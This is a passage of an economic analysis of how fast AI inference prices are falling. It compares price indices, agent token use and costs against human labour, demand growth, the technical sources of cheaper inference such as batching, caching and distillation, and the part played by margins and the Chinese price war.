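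Both of those rates are far higher than his main result. The year explains some of the difference, since his main index's entire decline came in 2025, but even then it fell only 0.81 over eleven months. The rest comes from a different estimation method and a different group of models. Models with substantial use may have improved in value faster than models that were just on sale, but with 56 models the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

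The main index starts in January 2025, after the steepest cuts from GPT-4's launch price, but this seems to explain little of its slower fall. When Zhu ran a single regression from February 2024, the decline was even slower, at 23 percent a year (1.3-fold), and the estimate was consistent with no decline at all. Zhang and colleagues found 71 percent over nearly the same period with a similar type of regression. The difference most likely comes from how the models were weighted and selected.

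Zhu's data only modestly support the explanation that threshold rates are higher because they follow the cheapest seller rather than the average one. The lowest price per token fell 37 percent a year (1.6-fold) among models above the median capability of January 2025 and 57 percent (2.3-fold) among those above the 75th percentile, although the second figure is very sensitive to error in the capability scores. Both rates are within the range of his hedonic estimates and well below 13-fold.

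One possible reason is that his thresholds were easy to meet. Half the models on sale in January 2025 already met the lower one, and prices fall more slowly for older levels of performance. His capability scale also combines many benchmarks, so a cheap model that is good at one kind of test may pass a threshold on that test but not on his scale.

Most of the indices also measure the price per token, while Roodman and Gundlach et al. measure the cost of completing a test. Although the price per token overstates the decline when newer models use more tokens, it can also understate it, because a strong new model may need very little reasoning to match an older model's score. Roodman's method captures that saving by searching for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget.

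Zhu estimated a quality-adjusted price per completed task. Each year, one version of this index rose 36 percent, another more than doubled, and a third fell 38 percent (1.6-fold). None of these changes differed reliably from zero. The main limitation was that Artificial Analysis had measured token use only once, in July or August 2026, so he had to apply those counts to every earlier month. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study. He therefore says that his results cannot test the 13-fold decline. They do not show that completed tasks became cheaper, nor are they evidence against Epoch AI's finding.

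All the indices are limited by their use of list prices. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve note, omits a series of token prices because posted rates may differ from what large companies pay under contract. If discounts have grown, prices have fallen faster than the indices show. This is less of a problem for Zhang and colleagues, since OpenRouter's customers pay the list price plus a small fee. But those customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so they probably benefit from new models sooner than most buyers.

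### Which rate answers which question

| Question | Source | Annual factor | Fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does a customer save by staying with the same model? | Zhu, matched models | 1.07 | 7% |
| How much less do buyers pay per token, whatever the quality? | Zhang and colleagues, average price paid | 1.2 | 17% |
| How much cheaper is a given capability across all the models on sale? | Zhu, main hedonic index | 1.7 | 40% |
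| How much cheaper is it across the models that people use? | Zhang and colleagues, weighted hedonic index | 3.4 | 71% |
| How much cheaper is a fixed test score for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest option? | Gundlach and colleagues | 5–10 | 80–90% |
| The same, over a longer period and other tests | Roodman | 13 | 92% |

The last two rows are the best guide to what the technology can do at its cheapest, provided the test scores are sound. The weighted hedonic index is more suitable for comparison with solar panels or batteries, because those price series track what buyers typically pay per unit, not the lowest price available. On a logarithmic scale, an AI price decline of 71 percent a year is about nine times as fast as the decline for solar modules and nearly three times as fast as that for internet transit. A decline of 40 percent is about four times as fast as solar and only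 slightly faster than transit. The lowest of Zhu's six estimates, 29 percent, is slower than transit but still more than twice as fast as solar, although its margin of error includes no decline.

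## If AI is getting cheaper, why do bills rise?

Last year's performance keeps getting cheaper, but this year's best model often costs more to run than its predecessor did. In July 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna at a fifth of the token price of GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares the two models on 23 benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 did better on 14 of them and Luna on 9. A customer who found Luna good enough and used the same number of tokens as before would save 80 percent.

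Many customers want the best model rather than a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each of their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the price of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

### More tokens for each task

The bill for a task is the price per token times the number of tokens. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 50,000 tokens on a task, so the bill is 50 cents. A year later the token price has fallen 5-fold, to $2 per million, but the best new model uses 20 times as many tokens, or a million per task. The bill is now $2, four times as high. A customer who still needs only the 50,000-token answer now pays 10 cents.

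Reasoning models spend many tokens on their working, which providers bill as output. Agents, which are models that carry out a job in many steps with tools such as a code editor, can use far more. At each step, the model usually has to process the whole record of the job so far. If the record grows by a tokens per step, the total input after n steps is roughly

a · n² / 2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context and the model processes the whole context again at every step, a 100-step job takes about 5 million input tokens and a 200-step job takes about 20 million.

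Agent software limits this growth by trimming or summarising the record. Providers also give large discounts on cached text, which the model has already processed. Because an agent's job consists largely of these cheap cached tokens, more use of agents can raise the bill while lowering the average price per token. An OpenRouter executive gave caching as one reason token prices fell during 2026, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026).

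A low token price is a poor guide to the cost of a job. *InfraBench* (2026) tests agents that manage computer infrastructure. Three passes over the same 12 tasks cost $0.82 with the cheapest model and $193.93 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which used about 228 million input tokens. Claude Fable 5 did better than Gemini and cost $57.82. The software around the model also affects cost. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's cost per data-analysis task rose from $0.34 to $2.67 when the software periodically compressed the model's memory, because the model kept rechecking its earlier work.

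Newer models don't always use more tokens. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Astra cost only about 60 percent more per task at the highest setting, because it used fewer tokens. Astra also matched the leading score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at $3.26 a task, compared with $7.63 for Fable. So the cost of the best available score can fall, and the 3- to 18-fold annual increase, which comes from data that end in November 2025, may not have continued.

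### How much progress came from higher spending?

If scores rose only because developers spent more on each answer, they would be weak evidence of better technology. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by fitting two equations to the same models:

logit(Y) = α + β · t + ε

logit(Y) = α + β′ · t + γ · log P + ε

As in the price regression, Y is the score, t is time in years and P is the cost of running the benchmark. β measures how fast scores rose, and β′ measures how fast they rose among models that cost the same to run. β′ would be zero if spending explained all the progress, and would equal β if it explained none.

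They ran the test on the few models that set a new record score and on best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Best-value models, time only | Best-value models, with cost | Record-setters, time only | Record-setters, with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
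| AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

For best-value models on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost cuts the trend by about half, from 1.30 to 0.68. Starting from a score of 50 percent, the first trend leads to 79 percent a year later and the second to 66 percent. Controlling for cost reduces the trend much less for software (19 percent) and mathematics (15 percent). Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts during training, improved scores on those two tests without directly making the models more expensive to run. On the AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run could match the score a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier.

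The finding that half of progress is associated with higher spending applies to one test and one group of models. Among the seven record-setters on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost does not change the estimated rate of progress. This is weak evidence against the finding, because each record-setter beats all earlier models by definition. The date alone therefore explains 97 percent of the variation in scores, which leaves little for cost to explain. On the AIME, the regression implies that spending more lowers the score, which suggests that five models are too few for a reliable estimate.

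The larger sample has a different problem. Developers often use their best training methods on their most expensive models, so the estimated effect of cost may include the effect of better methods. But whatever the true share due to cost, it doesn't weaken the evidence that a fixed score has become cheaper, because that comparison leaves out any extra spending that buys a higher score.

### The hourly cost of an agent

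METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. This horizon has grown exponentially. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* what happens if the agents' costs grow even faster.

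He divided the cost of a task at the model's horizon by the length of that task to get an hourly cost. If horizons and costs both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same, and so does the comparison with a human's wages. If costs grow faster than horizons, the longest tasks that AI can do become less economical.

Ord took his figures from a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows as its budget rises. The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Past each model's lowest-cost point, each extra dollar extended the time horizon by less. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour near its limit. GPT-5 went from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on 1.5-hour tasks, of which it would fail half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs.

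Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. The chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models based on the prices of o1, an expensive earlier model. He thought the true costs could be several times lower.

In February 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied that all the models in this analysis had been among the best at release, so it couldn't show how cheap their abilities would later become. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score, and the cost of reaching it had fallen roughly 3-fold in eight months, equivalent to about 5-fold (81 percent) a year. Denain warned that the decline might slow, because models below a certain size probably can't be capable general agents, and because small models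 trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

The two positions are closer than they look. Ord accepts that people could wait for the cost to come down, so the disagreement is about how long they would have to wait. If an agent first costs k times as much as a human, and its cost falls by a factor of f each year, it matches the human after

ln k / ln f

years. For o3 at $350 an hour, k is about 2.9, so the wait is eight months if costs fall 5-fold a year and under six if they fall 10-fold. Ord's prediction that practical use will lag further and further behind requires k to keep rising. If k doubled every year, the wait would grow by about four to five months annually.

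### Is an agent cheaper than a person?

A larger total cost need not mean a larger k. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a longer job costs more whether a human or an AI does it. Spending becomes unsustainable only when it rises as a share of what a human would charge. The article's charts use invented data, so they clarify the question but don't settle it. The questions in GPQA Diamond never change, so longer jobs can't explain its rising cost. But even at 30 cents a question, as in Roodman and Bye's example from 2025, that cost is still a tiny fraction of a scientist's fee.

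A 2026 analysis of METR's data directly measured AI's cost as a share of human cost. For each model, the analyst took tasks it had completed that were close in length to its time horizon, estimated the cost from the tokens used, and divided by the cost of human labour. Frontier models cost roughly 3 percent as much as human labour, and this share showed no upward trend as their horizons grew. Capping the budget at 1/32 of human cost hardly slowed progress, and horizons still doubled about every three months.

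Ord's figures were higher because METR's chart applies one budget limit to every task. A model reaches a two-hour horizon partly by solving some tasks that take a human four hours or more, so the limit must be high enough for those. Dividing that limit by two hours overstates the hourly cost of a typical two-hour task. GPT-5 completed one- to two-hour tasks for a median of $1.29, but under Ord's method it needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon of that length.

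The 3 percent figure has weaknesses of its own:

- It counts only successful attempts, and models may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for their length. Including failures raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but hardly changed it for most other models.
- The data give total tokens without separating input from output, so the analyst assumed an even split. Differences in agent software also make costs hard to compare between models.
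- METR says its human times are probably too long, because the people it timed didn't know the projects. For tasks of eight hours or more, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of 31 and estimated the rest.
- There were only 14 tasks in the one- to four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 stood, according to *How to game the METR plot*.
- The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark. Time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, as METR (2026) notes.

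These problems matter more for the trend than for the level. If an engineer who knew the project needed only a fifth of METR's time, the ratio would rise from 3 to 15 percent, which is still low.

The cost of checking may matter more. At a 50 percent success rate, a buyer needs two attempts on average, so the AI costs about 6 percent as much as human labour. If a person must also check each attempt, and checking takes a tenth of the time needed to do the task, the total is 2 × (3 + 10) = 26 percent. Most of that is wages, which don't fall when tokens get cheaper. For well-defined software tasks, the evidence favours the view that AI is affordable at its limit, but it has little bearing on work that is hard to check.

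### Cheaper use leads to more use

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power found so many new uses. People who expect AI spending to keep growing often cite this Jevons effect. It concerns quantities, however, and a seller also needs revenue to grow. If a 1 percent price cut raises use by ε percent, spending is proportional to

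P^(1 − ε)

where P is the price. Use grows whenever ε is above zero, but a price cut increases spending only if ε is above 1.

AI use is growing fast. Google (2025) reported processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in October 2025, over 20 times as many as a year earlier. By May 2026 the figure was 3.2 quadrillion, according to AllMind's *Google's latest AI numbers are huge*. That increase is equivalent to about 4.7-fold growth a year, much slower than before. Token counts overstate the growth in useful work, though, because a model that reasons at greater length uses more tokens for the same answer.

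Many companies' bills rose as well. The Next Web's *Token prices fell 98%. Enterprise AI bills tripled* reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding by April. Uber later set a limit of $1,500 a month per employee, according to Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*. The Next Web attributes the tripling in its headline to an 18.6-fold rise in tokens per developer. But if prices fell 98 percent, 18.6 times as many tokens would cost 63 percent less. For the bill per developer to triple, the price paid per token could have fallen only about 84 percent. The figures may cover different periods or companies, or the 98 percent may describe models that these companies had stopped using.

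Very large bills are also rare. Among businesses that manage their spending through Ramp, the top 1 percent spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI in July 2026, compared with $11.95 at the median firm, according to Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

Since then, growth in business spending has faltered. By October, Ramp's index of the token prices that businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen 48 percent from its February peak, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). At that price, customers must buy 1.9 times as many tokens to spend the same amount. In August and September, they used more tokens but their spending stayed flat, which Ramp had not seen before. By late November, spending growth had slowed sharply, especially among the heaviest users, Phillips reports.

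Flat spending while prices fall would imply that ε is about 1. The true response to price is probably weaker, because some of the extra use would have come anyway as businesses found new tasks for AI. Two months of data from one company's customers can't establish a lasting figure, and they don't cover consumers, many of whom pay a flat monthly rate that may be below cost. Other measures were still growing quickly. Google's cloud revenue rose 82 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) credited the rise to demand for AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that coding-agent use by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month.

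### Did solar panels or batteries have an equivalent?

Solar power has always had expensive products at the top of its range. The cells on satellites convert more sunlight than rooftop panels and cost far more per watt. Few other buyers want them, because the output of ordinary panels adds up. A household that needs more power can install more of them if it has the roof space.

Batteries are a closer parallel because car makers used cheaper cells to build bigger packs. At the 2024 average of $115 per kilowatt-hour, a 24-kilowatt-hour pack, the size in Nissan's first Leaf, would cost about $2,800, and a 75-kilowatt-hour pack about $8,600. A larger pack, like an agent that works for longer, raises the bill without making the technology less efficient. But kilowatt-hours add up just as watts do, so the price per kilowatt-hour still reflects what the buyer gets.

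AI performance doesn't add up the way watts do. A hundred answers from a weak model can replace one from a strong model only if the weak model is sometimes right and someone can tell when. Buyers with hard problems therefore have to pay for the best model, however cheap older levels of performance become. The price of a fixed level of performance is the right counterpart to the price of a watt for judging whether the technology has improved, but it is a worse guide to what customers pay.

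How much bills rise depends on how many buyers need the best models. Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that frontier models accounted for 45 percent of the tokens used by Ramp's customers, down from a peak of 53 percent in August. Some firms had made cheaper models the default because they were good enough for most work. Few had switched to open-weight models, although Phillips lists such switching among the causes of falling token prices. The more work that older levels of performance can handle, the more buyers will take the price cut, as they do with solar panels, instead of spending it on a better model.

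## What makes AI cheaper to run?

AI has become cheaper to run because newer models need less computation to reach the same score, and because the companies that run models for customers get more work out of each chip. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better chips lower the price of a given score about 1.4-fold (30 percent) a year, and that better algorithms, meaning every technical improvement outside the hardware, lower it about 3-fold (67 percent). Competition between sellers probably explains the rest. Measurements that don't rely on prices also show large technical gains, though some suggest that algorithms have improved more slowly than 3-fold a year.

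### Where the cost comes from

A host pays for chips, and for the buildings and electricity that keep them running. The unit cost of an answer is roughly

cost of a chip-hour / answers per chip-hour

For each token, a chip performs about two arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses and moves those parameters from memory to its processors. The slower of these two tasks limits the chip's speed. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), arithmetic is usually the bottleneck while a model processes the customer's text, because the chips can work on all of it in parallel. Memory is usually the bottleneck while the model generates its reply, one token at a time. A technique that saves arithmetic does little when memory is the bottleneck, so the savings from different techniques don't simply multiply.

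### Fewer parameters for the same score

Training a small model on more data can make it match a larger one. DeepMind's Chinchilla, from 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion. Both score about 67 percent on MMLU, though better data and design probably helped Llama too. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Llama needed about a fifth more arithmetic to train, but it needs only about a ninth as much for each token it generates. This method raises training costs and lowers inference costs, which saves money overall if enough people use the model.

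Distillation means training a small model on a large one's outputs. These outputs can be worked solutions or the probability of every possible next token, and a small model learns more from either than from ordinary text. In an earlier post on the LessWrong forum, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues list distillation and longer training among the causes of falling prices, but they don't estimate the two effects separately.

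A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. At two operations per parameter, a token takes 64 billion operations, about 31 times fewer than the 2 trillion it would take if the model used all its parameters.

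The saving at fixed performance is smaller than that, because a model that used all trillion parameters for every token would probably score higher. The design also doesn't save memory, because the host must store every expert, and nearly all of them are in use when it serves many customers at once.

Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight mixture-of-experts and dense models. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were cheaper at the lowest scores on GPQA Diamond but stopped improving at around 60 percent. Mixture-of-experts models offered the best value at higher scores, but they also tended to be newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

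### More tokens from each chip

Hosts can store each parameter with fewer digits. A trillion parameters fill 2 terabytes of memory at 16 bits each but 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the chips have a quarter as much data to move. Rounding too coarsely makes a model's answers worse, and 4 bits leaves little room for further savings of this kind.

Batching, which means serving many customers at the same time, makes AI cheaper to run. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* describes a single request to a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters, running on 20 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. For each token, the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds and moving the parameters takes 27 milliseconds, so the processors are idle more than 99 percent of the time. If other customers' requests are waiting, the chips can move the parameters once and use them for all the requests.

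Epoch AI modelled this for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the time in milliseconds to serve a batch of B customers is the larger of

1.5 · B and 869 + 0.5 · B

Moving the parameters takes 869 milliseconds, however many customers share that time. The rack costs the same per hour in every case, so the cost per token falls as output rises.

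| Customers in the batch | Time to serve them all | Output tokens per second | Cost per token (100 customers = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 100 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 29 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 16 |

Beyond about 870 customers, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and larger batches no longer reduce costs. With 25,000 tokens of input, this happens at about 130 customers. These figures are for an ideal machine. After calibrating the model against real tests, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a full rack by more than a third.

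Batching, which means processing many requests together, lowers costs only for a host with enough customers, so part of the fall in unit cost may come from AI's popularity rather than from new techniques. This is still a physical saving, because each answer takes less chip time.

Speculative decoding uses a small model to guess the next few tokens and the main model to check all the guesses in one pass. Each correct guess saves a pass through the main model. Epoch AI estimates that the technique raises a host's total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

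Providers can discount cached text because a model stores intermediate results for each token it processes, and a host can keep these results between requests. If an agent sends 24,000 tokens that the model has already processed and 1,000 new ones, the chips have to process only the new ones. Agents benefit most from this. They used 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for humans, according to OpenRouter figures cited in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026).

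Caching uses memory. Kimi K2.6's stored results take about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, so 128,000 tokens take about 4.5 gigabytes. Long conversations between agents and models can force hosts to move the cache to slower memory, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips of NVIDIA's latest two types sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second from requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million from requests with 128,000. So on the same chips, an output token costs about 40 times as much with the longer input.

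### Dividing the price fall into its causes

Few companies publish how much computation their models use, so Gundlach and colleagues inferred the causes from prices:

1. They estimated how fast prices fell for best-value models of all kinds.
2. They repeated the estimate for open-weight models alone, using their prices as a stand-in for cost.
3. They interpreted the gap between the closed-model and open-weight trends as the effect of growing competition.
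4. They divided the open-weight trend by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remainder to algorithms.

The table applies these steps to their published estimates, using the trend for all models instead of a separate trend for closed models. Each entry is an annual factor, with the percentage fall in brackets.

| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All best-value models | 5.3 (81%) | 11.7 (91%) |
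| Open-weight models only | 4.6 (78%) | 4.7 (79%) |
| Competition | 1.15 (13%) | 2.5 (60%) |
| Chips | 1.43 (30%) | 1.43 (30%) |
| Algorithms | 3.2 (69%) | 3.3 (69%) |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 70 percent of the fall in price on GPQA Diamond and 48 percent on the AIME. Competition accounts for 9 percent on GPQA Diamond and 37 percent on the AIME. The 90 percent intervals are wide. For the open-weight trend, they are roughly 2- to 10-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 2- to 11-fold on the AIME. The effect of competition is the ratio of two such uncertain numbers, so its size is very uncertain.

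The choice of models matters even more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only the best-value ones, prices on GPQA Diamond fell 1.2-fold (18 percent) a year. That is less than the assumed gain from chips, so taken literally, it would mean that algorithms got worse. The 3-fold estimate describes progress among the best-value models and is weak evidence about the typical model.

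The hardware figure also appears to contain a small mistake. Gundlach and colleagues divided by 1.43 because they took the cost of a fixed amount of computing to fall 30 percent a year. But their source, *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year* by Robi Rahman of Epoch AI, implies an annual factor of 1.3, or a 23 percent fall in cost. Using 1.3 raises the estimate for algorithms to about 3.5-fold (72 percent) a year.

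### Do open-weight prices reflect cost?

A constant profit margin would not affect the estimate, because it would raise every price by the same proportion, but a shrinking margin would make prices fall faster than costs. If the hosts of open-weight models had a margin of 50 percent when the data begin in April 2024 and none when they end in November 2025, that alone would have halved prices in 19 months, a fall of 1.55-fold (35 percent) a year. Removing this effect would reduce the measured annual fall on GPQA Diamond from 4.6-fold to 3.0-fold (66 percent). Sales below cost could distort the trend further. In May 2026, Epoch AI guessed that Moonshot served Kimi K2.6 at close to cost, while OpenAI had a gross margin of about 50 percent on its GPT models.

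A reader of the LessWrong post questioned whether the lowest open-weight price equals the cost of the computing. Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many hosts probably set prices for fast service, and hoped that using the cheapest host for each model would reduce the problem. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between speed and cost. In the batching example, a host with 100 customers in a batch finishes about 30 percent sooner than one with 869, but at six times the cost per token. Prices therefore understate technical progress if hosts now offer faster service than they did in 2024, and overstate it if the service is slower.

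The choice of data biases the measured price decline upward somewhat. A model's lowest price sometimes rose, usually because a cheap host had stopped offering it, and Gundlach and colleagues left these increases out. They also left out prices of zero, which they took to be promotions.

The LessWrong post removed the effect of hardware in another way, by comparing the mid-2025 prices of older and newer models. Hosts ran all of them on current chips, so better hardware could not explain why the newer models were cheaper. Regressions showed prices falling 3- to 4-fold (67 to 75 percent) a year for open-weight models, and tracking the cheapest model at each level of performance showed a fall of about 12-fold (92 percent) a year. This method does not capture savings from better serving software, which lowers the cost of old and new models alike, but it still supports the view that much of the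 decline comes from the models themselves. Input token prices fell almost twice as fast as output token prices.

Open-weight prices can represent the whole industry only if open-weight models also improve at about the same pace as closed ones. Stewart reported in June 2026 that open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models since January, a slightly longer lag than in October 2025. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months in October 2026. A steady lag delays the trend without changing its slope, and a lag that grows by a few weeks changes the slope very little. In November 2025, open-weight models already made up most of the best-value options among cheap and mid-priced models.

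Closed developers may still have secret technical advantages. If their unit costs fell faster than those of open-weight models, the decomposition would wrongly count that progress as competition. Gundlach and colleagues' one piece of evidence for competition is that, among models scoring 40 to 60 percent on GPQA Diamond, closed-model prices dropped suddenly and open-weight prices did not.

A host of an open-weight model pays nothing for the research behind it, and a developer that trains a small model on the outputs of another company's large one, known as distillation, avoids some of that cost too. Open-weight prices therefore leave out much of the cost of creating the model. They are still a fair guide to the cost of running it, because a small model takes fewer operations per token no matter who paid for the large one. But if distillation drives much of the decline in prices, that decline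 depends on someone continuing to pay for large models, and the owners of those models may not earn enough from them to do so.

### Measurements that don't depend on prices

Gundlach and colleagues compare their estimate of 3-fold a year with a study of energy use. *Intelligence per watt* (Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2025) measured how efficiently small models on local devices turn power into correct answers. With hardware held constant, efficiency improved 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025. That is about 1.8-fold (43 percent) a year, or about half the rate of algorithms in the price data on a logarithmic scale. Local devices usually serve one person at a time and so gain nothing from batching, which may explain part of the difference.

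*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that counts a chip's memory and its communication with other chips as well as its arithmetic speed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, combined this index with sales data and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power, measured as 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold.

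Most of the growth in both raw computing power and the agent work it could support could come from buying more chips, which does not make anything cheaper. The amount of work supported per unit of computing power is more informative. It rose to about 1.8 times its level a year earlier, so the same work needed 43 percent less computing power.

Gundlach and colleagues based their hardware trend on raw computing power per dollar, so if chips improved faster at inference than at arithmetic, their decomposition counted some hardware progress as algorithmic progress. If the extra 1.8-fold gain had also applied in 2024 and 2025, and buyers had paid nothing more for it, better chips would have lowered costs about 2.3-fold (57 percent) a year, leaving about 2-fold (50 percent) for algorithms. Both assumptions favor a larger role for chips, so the true figure for algorithms could well lie between 2-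 and 3.5-fold. This correction would shift some of the progress from algorithms to hardware without changing the total.

Artificial Analysis tests complete systems by replaying real coding-agent jobs. It measures how many agents a system can support at a required speed, then divides by the power the system draws. Forkast reports that NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, supported 91,507 agents per megawatt at a minimum of 20 tokens a second each. That is about 20 times as many as the older H200, or about 11 watts per agent compared with roughly 220. NVIDIA describes the gain as "up to 20x". AMD's MI355X supported 3,551 agents per megawatt, but Artificial Analysis set up that system itself, so AMD may be able to improve on the result. None of these figures includes the price of the chips, so a 20-fold gain per megawatt doesn't mean a 20-fold fall in unit cost.

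### What a shortage of chips would hide

Chips and memory appear to have been scarce in 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, while token use was growing about 10-fold. The demand figure is rough because it mixes small models with large ones. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. In October, Downing described a growing shortage of memory, which agents' expanding caches could make worse.

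A chip shortage lets chip owners charge more, which raises the price of an answer even if the answer takes no more chip time. Prices therefore understate technical progress during a shortage and overstate it during a price war. If the cost of a chip-hour rises 20 percent while the cost of an answer falls 80 percent, each chip-hour must be producing six times as many answers.

Electricity prices matter less. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an agent that draws 220 watts uses about 2 cents of electricity an hour, and one that draws 11 watts uses about a tenth of a cent. Doubling the price of electricity would hardly change an efficient system's running costs, though a lack of grid connections could limit how many chips a company can run.

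Stewart reported that the price of a given level of performance was still falling in October 2026, despite the shortage. If the cost of a chip-hour was rising, answers per chip-hour must have grown faster than prices fell, unless sellers were cutting their margins. Epoch AI had predicted that a shortage would make tokens from the largest models more expensive and push everyday users towards smaller models, which would keep becoming more capable through efficiency gains.

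## How far do subsidies and price wars distort the signal?

A seller can cut its price by lowering its unit cost or by accepting a smaller margin, and a buyer who sees only the price can't tell which has happened. Because the margin is the share of the price left after unit cost,

price = unit cost / (1 − margin)

Suppose a price falls from $10 to $1 while the margin goes from 80 percent to minus 50 percent. Unit cost was $2 before the cut and $1.50 after it. The price fell by a factor of 10, but the cost fell by a factor of only 1.33, and the change in margin accounts for the remaining factor of 7.5. Using the price cut to measure technical progress would therefore greatly overstate it.

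### How much can a margin explain?

Comparing two dates, the identity becomes

fall in price = fall in unit cost × (1 − new margin) / (1 − old margin)

with both falls written as factors. A margin that moves from 60 percent to minus 50 percent contributes 1.5 / 0.4, or 3.75-fold. It does so once. To get another 3.75-fold cut the next year with no change in unit cost, the seller would have to spend $5.63 for every dollar it took in, and the year after that $21.

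A price that falls 13-fold a year for three years falls about 2,200-fold. After removing a 3.75-fold margin effect, unit cost still falls nearly 590-fold, or 8.4-fold a year (88 percent). The same margin effect would account for a much larger share of the decline at the slower estimated rates. The table assumes that each rate lasted three years and removes first the 3.75-fold effect, then the 7.5-fold effect from the opening example.

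| Measured fall in price a year | Fall in cost if margins explain 3.75-fold | Fall in cost if margins explain 7.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman, 13-fold (92%) | 8.4-fold (88%) | 6.6-fold (85%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, weighted index, 3.4-fold (71%) | 2.2-fold (54%) | 1.7-fold (42%) |
| Zhu, main index, 1.7-fold (40%) | 1.1-fold (9%) | none; costs rise 15% |

So a price war could not have produced Roodman's result, but it could have produced most of Zhu's.

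The formula sets no upper limit, since a company that gives its product away has an infinitely negative margin. In practice, the limit is how much loss investors or a richer parent company will cover. The seller loses a fixed amount on every unit, and low prices attract more use, so the total loss keeps growing.

### The Chinese price war

On 6 May 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V2, an open-weight model, at 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Within days its rival Zhipu cut the price of one of its models from 5 yuan to 1. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its main model at 0.8 yuan for input on 15 May. On 21 May Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-Long by 97.5 percent, from 20 yuan to 0.5, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free a few hours later. Tencent followed with a free model the next day.

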